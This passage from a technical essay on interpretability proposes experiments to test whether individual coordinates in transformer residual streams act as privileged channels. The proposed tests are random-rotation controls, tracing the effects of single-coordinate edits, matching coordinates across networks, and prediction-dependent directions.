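The edit should nearly remove the concept if later layers count signs, and make no difference if they add up the values. The second result seems more likely, because the query, key, value and first MLP matrices all take weighted sums of LayerNorm's outputs. Experimenters would need to keep each change within the coordinate's normal range, spreading the compensation over several coordinates if necessary.

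### Repeating the measurements on rotated axes

The most direct test is to repeat each measurement after randomly rotating the coordinate axes. Nalagatla compares the results with untrained networks, random groups and shuffled signs, but not with rotated axes. The reading experiments could be repeated without rerunning the vision models, by multiplying the 1,000 stored CLS vectors by a random rotation matrix $Q$, recomputing the scores, and doing this for perhaps 100 different rotations.

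| Measurement | If the axes are arbitrary | If coordinates are channels |
|---|---|---|
| Information shared by pairs of signs | about the same after rotation | rises |
| Best single coordinate for a class | about the same | falls |
| Nearest neighbours by sign | about the same | falls |
| Linear probe against neural network | about the same | about the same |
| Effect of reversing a concept's signs | about the same | falls |

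The last test needs a running network. If $S$ is a diagonal matrix with −1 for the axes to reverse and +1 for the others, the edited vector is

$$\mathbf{z}' = Q^{\top} S\,Q\,\mathbf{z}$$

The edit rotates the vector, reverses the chosen signs and rotates the vector back, so the weights don't change. For each rotation, the experimenters would have to find the concept's axes using the same method as for the original coordinates, and compare edits of equal length.

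Elhage and colleagues showed that this kind of control can reveal a difference, since rotating their language model's vectors reduced the kurtosis to almost exactly 3. De Varda and colleagues also found that the axes of language models differ somewhat from random rotations. Neither result shows how much the sign-reading performance in a vision transformer depends on the stored axes.

A few coordinates may be very large and nearly constant, which can distort the scores after a random rotation. Suppose one coordinate is 100 for every image and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The rotation adds a fixed offset to every new coordinate, typically about 3.6 in size. Most new coordinates would then have the same sign for nearly every image, and the scores would drop sharply even if the other 767 axes were arbitrary. Subtracting the average vector before rotating avoids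 this, but it must also be subtracted when scoring the original coordinates.

To search for concepts without labels, Nalagatla subtracts each coordinate's average before taking the sign, so the result depends on which average is used. In one comparison, the average was taken either from single tokens or from running text. The two averages had opposite signs in 48.5 per cent of the coordinates, because single tokens have much larger constant offsets. A coordinate's sign is therefore meaningful only relative to a specified baseline, and the wrong baseline could make rotated axes look better or worse than they are.

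A second version of the test would leave the few largest coordinates in place and rotate only the rest. If the scores fall after a full rotation but not after this partial one, the original axes matter only for the largest coordinates. If the scores fall after both, the axes also matter for the ordinary coordinates, as the claim of separate channels requires.

### Tracing a change to one coordinate

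Even a coordinate that scores higher than every rotated axis might not be causally isolated. To test this, one could replace one coordinate of the CLS token after a chosen block with its value from another image, then record the change in all coordinates after each later block. A value from another image is realistic on its own, whereas zero may be far outside an outlier coordinate's normal range. The new combination of values could still be unusual, so the donor image should be similar to the original.

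The experiment would need to report the total change in the other coordinates as well as the average. Suppose we change one coordinate by one standard deviation, and the next block changes each of the other 767 by 0.05 standard deviations. Each side effect is small, but their squares add up to about 1.9 (767 × 0.05²), compared with 1 for the original edit. About two-thirds of the squared change is therefore outside the edited coordinate.

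Changing one coordinate will inevitably affect others to some extent, because later layers use what they read from the residual stream. A test should therefore compare single-coordinate edits with edits of the same length along random directions, measuring how much of the later change still lies along the edited direction. Single-coordinate edits should stay more concentrated than edits along random directions if coordinates are isolated, and about equally concentrated if the axes are arbitrary.

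The experiment should also use probes to test whether the side effects of editing a coordinate change what can be read about unrelated features, and class scores to test whether they affect the classification. An edit could change hundreds of other coordinates without disturbing any unrelated feature if all those changes belong to the computation the edited coordinate takes part in.

Inspecting only the last layer isn't enough, because later layers can repair an edit, as they did when Nalagatla reversed signs in language models. In the 64-layer Qwen3-32B, concepts were about equally readable at layers 48 and 60 (AUROC of 0.91 and 0.90), but reversing their signs affected the output only at layer 60.

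In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Guda describes a similar recovery in other language models. A single early edit rotated the part of the vector within a small group of directions by more than 90 degrees. In the dense models, which use all their weights for every token, that part was back to within about a degree of its original direction by the second-to-last layer. Looking only at the end of such a network, one would think the edited directions were isolated, although other parts of the network must have supplied the content that restored them.

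Repair is especially likely for a CLS token because the patch tokens still hold the image content. One could repeat each edit with the attention weights and patch tokens fixed at their original values. If the side effects appear only then, attention had been repairing them. If they appear in neither version, the coordinate is more likely to be isolated. A third version would repeat the edit after every block so that the network cannot restore the old value.

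### Matching coordinates between networks

If training assigns content to individual coordinates for systematic reasons, two networks trained from different random starting points might develop matching coordinates. The coordinate numbers needn't agree, since nothing in the architecture distinguishes one coordinate from another. To test this, one would run the same images through both networks, correlate every coordinate of the first with every coordinate of the second, and find the best one-to-one pairing. A strong negative correlation should also count as a match, because flipping a coordinate's sign doesn't change the information it carries.

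The best match among 768 candidates will show some correlation by chance. Suppose the second network is a randomly rotated copy of the first, and the vectors vary equally in all directions. The true correlation between a coordinate in one network and a coordinate in the other is then typically about 0.036. With 1,000 images, sampling error adds about 0.032. The best of 768 candidates would therefore have a correlation of about 0.16, although the networks have no axes in common. If the vectors vary mainly in a few hundred dimensions, this chance correlation would be higher. If the coordinates did match, the correlations could approach 1.

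Two further comparisons help to interpret the result:

- Rotating the second network's vectors at random and pairing the coordinates again shows how much agreement arises without shared axes.
- Finding the single rotation that best aligns the two networks shows how much content they share, whatever their axes.

If the best rotation aligns the networks well but one-to-one pairing does no better than it does after a random rotation, the networks have learned similar content along different axes. If pairing works almost as well as the best rotation, the axes have also converged. Poor results from both would mean that the networks have learned different content, and would provide no evidence about the axes.

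Nalagatla calls the specialisation of individual coordinates a convergent property of transformers because similar sign statistics appeared in models trained on language, images and sound. But similar statistics can occur without matching coordinates. The DINOv2 and supervised ViT models in those experiments both have 768 coordinates and processed the same 1,000 images, so a first version of the matching test would need no new data. Training the same model twice, changing only the starting point, would give a clearer answer.

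If coordinates don't match across networks, they could still be channels within each network. One network might use one coordinate for fur and another for whiskers, while a second network divides the same content differently. Matching axes would be strong evidence that the coordinates are special, but they could still influence each other, so tracing is also needed to test whether they are isolated.

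### Whether privilege depends on content

All these tests assume that any special axes are the same for every input. Guda proposes that language models also have a privileged structure that depends on what the model is about to predict.

The method takes the row of the output matrix for the predicted token and removes that direction from the residual-stream vector. It then sorts the remaining directions by how much they vary between prompts. The group with the most variance is called D, and the next group is called S. On a set of short questions with fixed answers, D had only about four effective dimensions on average across ten instruction-tuned models, and this number did not grow with model width.

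Guda then scrambled one group at a time with a fixed random rotation, applied about 70 per cent of the way through the network at every generation step. "Changed framing" in the table means the model produced a different kind of response, such as asking about a story instead of continuing it.

| Scrambled directions | First changed token (average) | Changed framing |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1.17 | 42.3% |
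| S | 5.63 | 8.8% |
| 12 random dimensions | 22.86 | 1.5% |

The directions clearly differ in their effects, but the prediction may not be the reason. D contains more variance than S by construction, so scrambling it probably moves the vector further. If the vector's squared length were spread evenly across a 4,096-coordinate stream, twelve random dimensions would hold only about 0.3 per cent of it. Guda acknowledges that this random control is not entirely clean. Edits of equal length would show whether D has a special role apart from the size of the change.

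The role of the prediction is also uncertain because its direction lies about 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variance. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are typically about 89 degrees apart, so the prediction is closer to the main directions than chance would suggest, although Guda considers the angle surprising. The angle is still large enough that removing the prediction may barely change the main directions. D could then be nearly the same as the directions of highest variance, which one can find without knowing the prediction.

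Guda makes one comparison with ordinary variance ranking, measuring how tightly prompts cluster within each group of directions. Ranking by variance alone reproduced 80 per cent of the difference between the groups on the simplest prompts, but only 46 per cent on the most varied ones. Removing the predicted token's direction first therefore matters for this measure. Guda notes that there was no control that removed another token's direction, so the effect might not be specific to the predicted token.

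Even if the effect is specific, it would be a different kind of privilege from the one Elhage and colleagues studied. Guda's measures depend on angles, distances and variances, which stay the same if we rotate the residual stream and the output matrix together. The measures would therefore be identical in a rotated copy of the network, so they can't show that the stored coordinates are special. If Guda is right, though, a fixed list of directions might also miss part of the structure, because the directions that matter would change with the prediction.

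A simple version of the missing control is possible in a vision transformer. The final classifier has one row per class, so one could remove the predicted class's direction from the CLS token, examine the remaining variance, and repeat this for the runner-up and a random class. If the structure depends on the prediction, it should be clearest when the predicted class's direction is removed.
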